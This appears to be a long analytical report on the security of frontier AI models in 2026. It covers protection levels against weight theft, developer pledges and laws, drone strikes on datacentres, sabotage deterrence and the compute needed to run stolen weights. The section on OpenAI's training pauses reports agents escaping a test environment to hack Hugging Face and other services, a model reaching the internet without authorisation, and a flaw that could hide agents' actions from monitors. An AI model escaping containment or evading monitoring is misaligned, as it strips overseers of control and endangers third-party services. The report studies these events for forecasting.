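AI could make the attacker classes out of date. The classes are defined by an attacker's people, time and money, and AI systems that can hack would let a small group do the work of a large one. In Dean's forecast for August 2027, the leading company's AI can do as much hacking in a working day as a team of 250 top professionals. A ten-person criminal group with such a system would have more technical labour than the 100 people in an OC4 operation. But it would still lack a state's legal protection, undercover agents and access to communications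 networks, so it wouldn't fit either OC4 or the class for criminal groups.

Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws, so attackers won't necessarily gain overall. But the protections needed for each level will change. RAND's feasibility scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND expected to revise its benchmarks, especially the defences specific to AI. A company that meets the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer be able to stop a well-equipped criminal group.

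RAND thinks its assessment is more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because states probably have methods that no outside expert knows about. The assessment also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. If a company's own government might use its powers to take the weights, protecting them would be much harder than the levels suggest.

RAND intends the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a standard or a set of compliance rules. Turning SL5 into a standard would mean specifying equipment that didn't exist in 2024, including the tamper-proof devices for running models, and persuading companies to accept the cost. One commentator with experience of high-security systems predicted in an online discussion that companies would refuse the isolation and the restrictions on suppliers. In the commentator's experience, organisations that hear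 what strong security requires usually choose something much weaker and then treat it as equivalent.

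## How well are model weights protected, and when could that improve?

At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably keep most criminal hackers away from their model weights, but not the intelligence service of a major power. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews put both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3). *AI 2027* forecast roughly this level for this date, and in its scenario the leading company reaches SL5 within a year. That looks unlikely, because it depends on a very large government effort that had not begun.

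### What outsiders know

Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify their account. It is unclear who carried out the reviews, or whether the reviewers attacked the companies' systems or only checked a list of protections.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic had conceded in August that its protections were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached that level of protection. A company has little reason to exaggerate its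 own weaknesses, so the admission is good evidence about Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about rivals whose systems Anthropic can't inspect.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at about SL3, while *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them between SL2 and SL3. None of these judgements covers Google in any detail. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 but thought Google might already be at level 3 because it was older and more established.

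Some defences are visible from outside, and many of them target spies. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". An FBI veteran runs OpenAI's corporate security, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's superintelligence laboratory has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

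RAND's third level requires measures like these against insiders. They show that the companies take spying seriously, but they might not stop a spy. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

### Known leaks and break-ins

Nobody has publicly documented hackers copying the weights of a leading closed model. Alper says in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters) that few cases of weight theft of any kind are known.

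The best-known leaks began with people who had legitimate copies. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither model was the most capable of its day, but both leaks show why RAND wants companies to limit the number of copies. A partner's employee can leak the weights even if the developer protects its own copies well.

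Other reported breaches involved something other than weights. A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and datacentre software. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor on the day its limited release began. There is no report that the group copied the weights. Constantin also lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have worried Silicon Valley.

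The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, since thefts can go unnoticed or unreported. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences.

Khanna warned that the theft of one advanced model could wipe out America's lead over China. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. As a member of the minority party, Khanna could ask for the data but not compel the companies to hand it over. Even full answers would leave out any attempt the companies had not noticed.

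### What developers promise

Anthropic has published the most detailed commitments and has weakened them twice. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. That month, Anthropic first applied its third tier of protection, ASL-3, to a model.

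Just before activating ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed what they had to achieve. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop its third class of attacker, which includes such people. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which may partly explain why reviewers put Anthropic at or just below SL3.

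The larger change came in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that Anthropic's policy had until then rested on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against weight theft, and it had promised to pause if it couldn't do so in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version dropped that promise and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry.

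GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. But forecasters now have much less reason than before to expect that Anthropic will either improve its security as its models become more capable or stop development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few experts able to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate research in fields such as AI. Anthropic says it can't commit to this on its own because, if it paused while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

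This argument is stronger when applied to pausing than to security. A well-secured model is protected from theft whatever other companies do. But if a rival has an equally capable model with weaker security, a thief can steal that one instead, and Anthropic's spending on protection will have made little difference to the world. How much that matters depends on how far ahead the best-protected company is.

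Anthropic's plans for models that could automate research include "moonshot" projects, begun by April 2026, to find unusual ways of stopping the best-equipped attackers. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It calls such plans public goals rather than hard commitments, but promises to grade its progress in regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that AI's growing hacking ability was the main cause of changes to that month's report, including its appendix on weight security.

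The other developers have promised less or been less specific:

- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels by type of risk, from SL2 for models that could help make weapons to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.
- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required stronger security for models with "High" capability but did not use RAND's scale. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
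- xAI, now SpaceXAI, claimed in August 2025 that it could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its most important model information, which would be about SL3.
- Meta promised in 2025 to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
- DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and several other leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their main models, so they have only unreleased models to protect.

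The reviews that the Financial Times described cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. For the rest, outsiders mostly have the companies' word.

### What the law requires

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires a particular RAND security level. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice must state which attackers their security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and must report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

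California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. A company that described weak protection and provided it would therefore comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

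Under California's incident-reporting law, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government secretly copied a model and used it for research, the company would therefore not have to report it. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for a federal law would remove this condition, so that any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights would count. That change would probably help forecasters more than any other legal reform, because it would produce a record of thefts that companies had detected.

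### AI 2027's forecast

Dean's security forecast gives a level for weights and another for algorithmic secrets, together with the number of employees who know the most valuable recent secrets. For OpenBrain, he projects:

| Date | Weights | Secrets | Employees with access to secrets | Of these, spies or coerced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 10 |
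| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 0 |

OpenBrain's weights are protected at security level 2 through 2025, level 3 at the end of 2026 and level 5 at the end of 2027, with levels rounded down. Dean expected companies to do little to improve security in 2025 because they gained more from giving many researchers access to the weights than from protecting them. He thought AI would begin to speed up AI research in 2026, so a lead over China would be worth more and companies would restrict the fast connections out of their datacentres.

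China steals Agent-2 in early 2027 anyway. The US government then helps OpenBrain rebuild its defences, while AI systems replace most of the staff who know its secrets.

The forecast of level 3 for the end of 2026 agrees well with the reported reviews. If the decimals are meaningful, real companies, at about 3.0, are roughly six months behind OpenBrain. The forecast for China has been less accurate. Dean expected DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer in the scenario, to be at 3.4 at the end of 2026, because he thought China would begin merging its AI companies in the middle of that year and would fear American sabotage. But the companies remained separate, and many continued to publish their weights.

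In the forecast, OpenBrain gains 1.1 security levels in the two years to December 2026, then 1.7 in the following year, which is about three times as fast. At the earlier pace, it would reach level 5 around the start of 2030. Even that date is optimistic, because each level is harder to reach than the one before.

Dean's text and table also give different dates for reaching level 5 on secrets. The table gives December 2027, but in the text Dean expects it in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

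He bases his estimate of spies on the Manhattan Project, America's secret programme to build the atomic bomb. He estimates that about 0.5 per cent of its thousand most important staff were spies. At that rate, a group of 200 employees would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Participants in his online poll gave somewhat lower odds. They put the chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include a spy or a coerced person at 51 per cent, even if it chose its staff to avoid this, and at 32 per cent for a Chinese project.

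### What the polls can support

In Dean's larger poll, 27 people at the Berkeley workshop responded to three statements:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 | 2 |
| No company will reach SL5 voluntarily, unless the law requires or strongly rewards it and the government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 | 5 |
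| With over $100 billion and top defence priority, the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 | 15 |

The 78 per cent is the share of participants who agreed, not the probability of a theft. A participant who thought a theft 55 per cent likely and one who was certain of it would both have agreed.

The sample of 27 is also very small, and it was not random. Even if it had been, the share of all AI security specialists who agreed with the first statement could plausibly lie anywhere between 59 and 89 per cent. For the second, the range would be 44 to 78 per cent, so the poll could not establish that most specialists agreed. The second statement also combines legal pressure with government help, and a participant might have thought that only one of them was necessary.

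Participants in the online poll, which received about nine answers, put the chance that OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028 at 41.5 per cent on average. They gave a 33 per cent chance that the US government, after discovering that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, would urgently intervene to bring security up to SL5 within six months.

Dean adjusted the first figure upwards because AI advances so fast in the scenario, and took the second as a reason to allow 12 months instead of six. His participants therefore considered the scenario's date for SL5 less likely than not. A sample of nine people is too small to distinguish a 40 per cent chance from a 60 per cent one, but their answers don't support the date.

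### Would one theft lead to more?

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 but not Agent-3 or Agent-4. Some readers found this naive and asked why a state that had succeeded once would stop. One of the scenario's authors replied in an online discussion that the choice had been close. The reasoning was that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft much harder and slower, and that China would gain little from one because it would be only two or three months behind by then.

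The main defence is a limit on outgoing traffic. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its datacentres, so that copying Agent-3's weights (about 10 terabytes) would take more than three months. If China is less than three months behind, the stolen model would be hardly better than China's own by the time the copy finished.

The time a theft takes depends on how much data the thief must copy. If compression made the file ten times smaller, as RAND advises companies to assume, the theft would take about nine days instead of three months, and the stolen model would still be new when it arrived. One person who reviewed the scenario before publication came to doubt traffic limits for this reason, citing better compression and a trend towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning. He guessed that China would probably steal the full weights again, and that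 it would also capture much of the value of the reinforcement learning by distillation.

The reviewer has the better argument on file size. The authors' other point, that a second large operation takes time to prepare, depends on how fast AI progresses. In the scenario, only a few months separate one model from the next, so a state has time for very few operations. If progress is slower, as it has been so far, the attacker has more time to prepare a second theft and the defender has more time to respond to the first.

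### What slows improvement

Restricting access to model weights also restricts the people who improve them. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading developer worked with model weights in their daily research in 2024. Under RAND's suggestions for SL3, only 50 of them could still work with the weights directly, and many of the others would find some experiments slow or impossible.

Stronger protection would slow research further. Rosen says it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers much more tightly and giving fewer employees access. She adds in 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* that the slower pace would have a real economic cost. A company that is only a few months ahead could lose its lead if it alone made these changes.

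Rented datacentres are a further obstacle, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights sit on machines that other companies own and maintain, and the developers have to rely on those companies to vet the technicians. One of the companies that rents datacentres to Anthropic, SpaceXAI, is a direct competitor.

A critic of Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders argued online that the definition covered anyone with physical or digital access to machines that process the weights, including hundreds of people outside Anthropic whose interests differ from the company's. Someone at Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access. The critic replied that a thief needs only access to the machine, whether or not it is authorised. The critic is right for the purposes of a security forecast. Confidential computing would reduce this risk once it is ready for production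 use.

Companies also have weak commercial incentives to protect model weights. They pay for security immediately, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Customers can't see whether a model's weights are safe, so better protection wins little business. Few companies would spend money on the estimated five years of research that SL5 could need while their rivals spent theirs on chips. Dean adds that open-weight models close to the frontier make it less worthwhile to guard a closed model.

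Companies have some reason to invest in securing model weights. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a theft that became public could hurt a newly listed company's share price. These motives justify paying for protection against criminals and competitors, but probably not against a state willing to spend $1 billion on one operation.

### Should governments help?

Companies lack some information and expertise that only governments have, such as knowledge of which methods foreign intelligence services use and whom they are trying to recruit. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, puts more of the burden on the companies and says that they should "be required to do a lot more". The two proposals complement each other, since a legal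 requirement would prevent a company from gaining an advantage by skimping on security.

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had not kept up. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum computing.

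Protecting model weights became more urgent in December, when US officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some widely used encryption. An adversary that stole the software could in theory read large amounts of secret Western data, although the officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, is less convinced that security needs anything new. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that companies could build on established security practices, and that the government should strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new institutions. He was speaking about AI security in general. RAND's benchmarks support his view for SL2 and much of SL3, where they consist largely of known good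 practice, but contradict it for SL5, which needs equipment that nobody had built when RAND published the benchmarks.

Government involvement also has dangers. An agency that helps guard the weights might gain the means to take them, or to influence what the company does with them. Requiring security clearances could exclude many foreign researchers. Governments also fail to protect their own secrets. American officials believe that China has stolen data on military aircraft, and spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy.

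These are good reasons not to give the agencies control of the models, but they don't apply to threat warnings, help with vetting or outside tests of a company's defences. Such help could plausibly bring the leading companies to SL4 before 2030. SL5 would take longer. If the five-year estimate is right and serious work begins in 2027, companies would reach it around 2032, unless AI systems do much of the work.

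## How can attacks and security failures stop or delay training?

A thief who copies a model leaves the owner with the original, whereas sabotage delays or prevents the victim's next model without giving anyone a copy. Compute forecasts usually leave out sabotage and assume that a company will use the chips it has. In 2026, however, drones hit datacentres in four countries, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training after its own models got past the limits meant to contain them.

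### Why a few sites and suppliers matter so much

Developers regularly save copies of a model while they train it, so an attacker who destroys a datacentre doesn't necessarily destroy the model. If a recent copy survives somewhere else, the developer loses only the work done since it was saved. But the developer can't continue training at the same speed until it finds other chips. Keeping extra copies can also make theft easier, because thieves have more targets.

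Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100e, which is less than 2 per cent of the world stock that Dean projects for the end of 2027 but nearly equal to OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025. Losing one such site could stop its owner's largest training run, even though it would barely change the world's total.

An attacker can stop training without hitting the chips by cutting off their electricity or cooling. Replacement transformers can take two years to arrive, and much of the cooling equipment is outdoors and visible to satellites.

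An attack on a supplier such as TSMC could do more damage. If it halved the industry's output for 2027, the world would lose about 30 million of the 60 million H100e that Dean expects that year, or 20 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Existing chips would keep working, so training could continue, but the largest runs could hardly grow.

A company can protect against the loss of one site by spreading its chips over several, but it has to pay for spare capacity. To keep 1 GW running after losing any one site, it needs 2 GW in total if it has two equal sites and 1.25 GW if it has five. At about $45 billion per gigawatt, the extra 0.25 GW in the five-site case would cost about $11 billion. The company can use the spare chips in normal times, but only for work it can drop in an emergency. Spreading a training run over several sites also keeps open the fast connections that thieves would need to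 steal the weights.

Datacentre operators can also harden their buildings. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker, for an article in Scientific American, that most of the industry's security standards are about keeping intruders out. Operators can put screens around generators and cooling units, hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance, and install radar and cameras to spot drones. Stopping a drone is harder, because aviation law usually forbids companies from jamming or shooting down aircraft without official permission, and some newer drones have no radio link to jam.

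Screens and nets should cost little compared with the chips, but they won't stop a missile. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. A gigawatt campus would be much harder to bury, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat that must be removed.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

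On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the Gulf. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed close enough to damage a third site in Bahrain. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. The Uptime Institute, which advises datacentre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

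AWS divides each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies so that customers can move their work if one zone fails. The strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard cloud backups failed because customers who had relied on a second zone could lose both.

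Recovery took much longer than it does after an ordinary outage. On 15 September, Amazon said it had permanently lost customer data in one Emirati zone and all its Bahraini zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. It was still trying to recover data in the other two Emirati zones.

Amazon has not said how many AI chips it lost. The reported outages affected services such as banking and payments, so the strikes probably had little direct effect on AI training. They may affect future datacentres more. OpenAI had agreed to become the first tenant of the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and eventually to take a fifth of it. Six months after the strikes, it still had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The report relied on unnamed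 sources and did not establish that the strikes caused the delay.

Datacentres became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine that September. A Russian strike on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv datacentre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. The strike affected only about one in 20 of its customers, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Russia's defence ministry has claimed many other strikes, most recently on a datacentre in Dnipro on 2 December. It said Ukraine's armed forces used the site to process intelligence and satellite images. The extent of the damage was unknown when CNews reported the claim.

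Ukraine struck back at Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and hit three of its main datacentres in four days:

| Date in October 2026 | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Fire; whole site shut down |
| 9 | Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir | Whole site shut down |

Yandex had practised for losing one datacentre by shutting one down and moving its work to the others, but it had not prepared to lose two and part of a third within days. After the Vladimir strike, the company put its cloud service into emergency mode and advised customers to use other providers.

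Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its AI models, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. On 26 October, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, but they were not yet back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). If so, the strikes put the two Sasovo machines out of use for at least 18 days without damaging them.

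Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services by 29 October, Vedomosti reported. But it could not recover 2.84 per cent of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

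These losses were tiny on a world scale. Yandex designed the Kaluga site for 63 megawatts, about a sixteenth of a gigawatt campus, and its supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, which preceded the H100. The losses were still serious for Russia. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that customers already occupied nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud capacity and that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts to spare. President Putin ordered private datacentres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for government use, and some companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

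### Would the threat of sabotage restrain states?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such vulnerability could keep the peace between major powers. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

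The argument starts with a state that sees a rival trying to build AI far more capable than humans. The rival might dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone might suffer if it loses control of the system. The state therefore has a strong reason to stop the project, and it probably can, because AI projects are vulnerable. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to begin. The paper presents this as a description of a situation that may soon exist, rather than as advocacy of attacks.

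*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar arrangement and describes possible attacks that escalate from cyberattacks and poisoning a rival's models to destroying datacentres or chip supply chains.

One objection is that a state can deter a project only if it can tell when the project becomes dangerous. Satellites can find a large datacentre, but a training run looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips. Outsiders' estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 differ severalfold, even though OpenAI has released the model. Better methods could also make a project more dangerous without any new buildings.

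A defender of MAIM can reply that states have spies as well as satellites, and that rivals could agree to inspections, but these methods work better for finding sites than for judging what happens inside them. A state that waits for proof may act too late, because the developer may already have copied the finished weights to several places, while acting on suspicion could mean attacking an ordinary commercial datacentre.

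Escalation is a more serious problem. China could hardly bomb a datacentre in Texas without risking war with the United States, so a threat to do so may not be believable. The usual reply is that a state can begin with covert cyberattacks, which carry less risk. But a cyberattack won't deter anyone if the victim mistakes it for a software fault, and may bring retaliation if the victim recognises it.

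The strikes in Russia and Ukraine suggest that the threat of retaliation may not deter attacks. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described his country's attacks as "mirror-like" responses to Russian ones, and Russia was still striking datacentres in December. But the two countries were already at war, so each had much less to lose by retaliating than two states at peace would.

A developer could also disperse its chips so that no single attack would stop it, but a delay of a few months may be enough for MAIM if the attacker can repeat it. Dispersed sites also still depend on the same few chip factories, and dispersal may help hackers. In Dean's forecast, China gathers its AI project at one isolated site, which it can protect well from cyberattacks, while American security suffers because the datacentres are spread out. But a single site is easier to bomb, so the best layout depends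 on which attack a state fears more.

Sabotage could therefore delay a very large and visible project, particularly one in a weaker country. It could prevent a race between the United States and China only if both sides recognised the same danger in time and limited their responses, and neither the Gulf strikes nor the war in Ukraine tested whether they would.

### AI 2027's estimate of cyber sabotage

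Dean forecasts a contest fought by AI hackers, without drones or missiles. He measures their skill by a "hacking horizon", the length of task on which an AI succeeds half the time. Length here means how long five top professionals working together would need. He then estimates how much each side slows the other:

| Date | OpenBrain's horizon divided by DeepCent's | Slowdown of DeepCent | Slowdown of OpenBrain |
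|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2.5 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 2.4 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 4 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 50 | 40% | 5% |

The slowdown applies to the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. DeepCent's factor is 200 in December 2027, and a 40 per cent slowdown implies that it would have been about 333 without American sabotage. In an example in one of Dean's notes, Chinese sabotage lowers OpenBrain's factor from 27.78 to 25 in August 2027. That is a 10 per cent slowdown, which conflicts with his table, where the slowdown is 3 per cent for OpenBrain and 10 per cent for DeepCent.

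The 40 per cent figure relies on Dean's ten-person online poll of January 2025. He asked participants to imagine a cyberwar in which China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day, and to estimate the horizon American AI would need to extend the US lead by at least a month within three months. Their answer came to 23.2 days. Gaining one month in three corresponds to slowing China by about a third, so Dean concluded that this would take a 10- to 50-fold advantage. His scenario reaches the top of that range in December 2027.

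The poll gives little support to a figure as exact as 40 per cent. The participants considered an AI with a one-day horizon, while DeepCent's has a horizon of 4,000 hours by the end of 2027. An AI that skilled could also find and repair flaws in its own side's systems, so a 50-fold lead might matter less than it would at a one-day horizon. Dean expects defenders to gain the advantage during 2028.

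He expected only minor attempts to corrupt training data in 2026 and a slowdown of 1 or 2 per cent by December. Neither government would likely announce such an attack, and a slowdown that small would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary delays of a research project.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI lost training time in 2026 because of its own AI agents, not an enemy attack. In July, the agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

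OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

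The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and had not lifted the hold by 18 August. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. It said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found, and blocked internet access.

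The end of the pause does not show that the systems are secure. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it in late October.

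### What pauses mean for compute forecasts

The two pauses with known dates lasted 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 12 per cent in 25 days. An error of that size is small in a forecast of a single run, where the plausible range can span a factor of six.

OpenAI's largest run probably lost more time, but how much is uncertain because the company's August post gives no planned start date. A six-week delay, for example, would leave the largest run on any given date about a sixth smaller than without the delay.

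During a pause, a company can move many of the affected chips to serving customers, pre-training or smaller experiments. The number of chips in use may stay close to the forecast even though the next model arrives late. If the paused work normally used a tenth of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, leaving those chips idle for 25 days would waste about $210 million at $2 per H100e-hour. That would be a small part of OpenAI's computing budget, but comparable to the cost of a large training run.

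Monitoring takes computing power even when training continues. OpenAI now runs automated checks on its most capable models during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, and on any use of Astra with tools. It estimates that these checks use roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference they monitor. Dean assumed that the leading company would spend 2 per cent of all its computing power on monitoring in 2026. That would be enough if OpenAI monitored inference equal to a tenth of its total computing power. If it monitored three times as much, it would need 6 per cent.

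Forecasters could allow for pauses by multiplying the length of a run by the share of time the developer can safely train. For OpenAI, that share would be about 93 per cent over the past year. It may fall as models become more capable, because both pauses followed incidents with advanced models. A company that released three new models a year and had to stop training for a month with each could train for only 75 per cent of the year.

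Even a short pause can matter in a close race. A 25-day pause is more than a quarter of a three-month lead, so a rival that kept training could noticeably narrow the gap, even with fewer chips.

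## What could an actor do with stolen weights?

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to repeat the research or the training run, but still needs chips to run the model. About 56 H100s can hold the 10-trillion-parameter model that *AI 2027* projects for early 2027, so a criminal group could afford to use it for a few tasks. Using it to speed up AI research on the scenario's scale would take hundreds of thousands of chips or more, and few countries have that many.

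### What theft saves and what it leaves out

Nevo and colleagues treat the weights as the product of everything that makes a frontier model expensive, citing training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model, someone who has copied the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights file.

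Stealing a model's weights saves an actor more than the cost of the training run. Denain and Wu estimate that for every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, it spent about nine on other research computing, which a thief also avoids. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, adds that a thief doesn't need the skilled team or the months of research time. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she points out that a thief can also modify the model and build on it.

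Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the knowledge to make the next model. Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture but few of the training methods. If the model was trained on the company's internal documents, however, a thief could question it about them. Some knowledge also comes only from experience. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND says that stolen blueprints are not enough to build the machines that make advanced chips. He thinks such experience may matter less in AI, a younger field.

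### How many chips does the model need?

At 4 bits per parameter, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes. Dean puts the average H100's memory at 90 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone takes 56 chips, or 63 of the 80-gigabyte version. At $2 per chip-hour, 56 H100s cost about $2,700 a day to rent.

To produce each token, the chips must read all the weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.6 terabytes per second, so 56 of them need about a fortieth of a second to read 5 terabytes of weights. One user would therefore get at most 40 tokens, or about 30 words, per second. The processors would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

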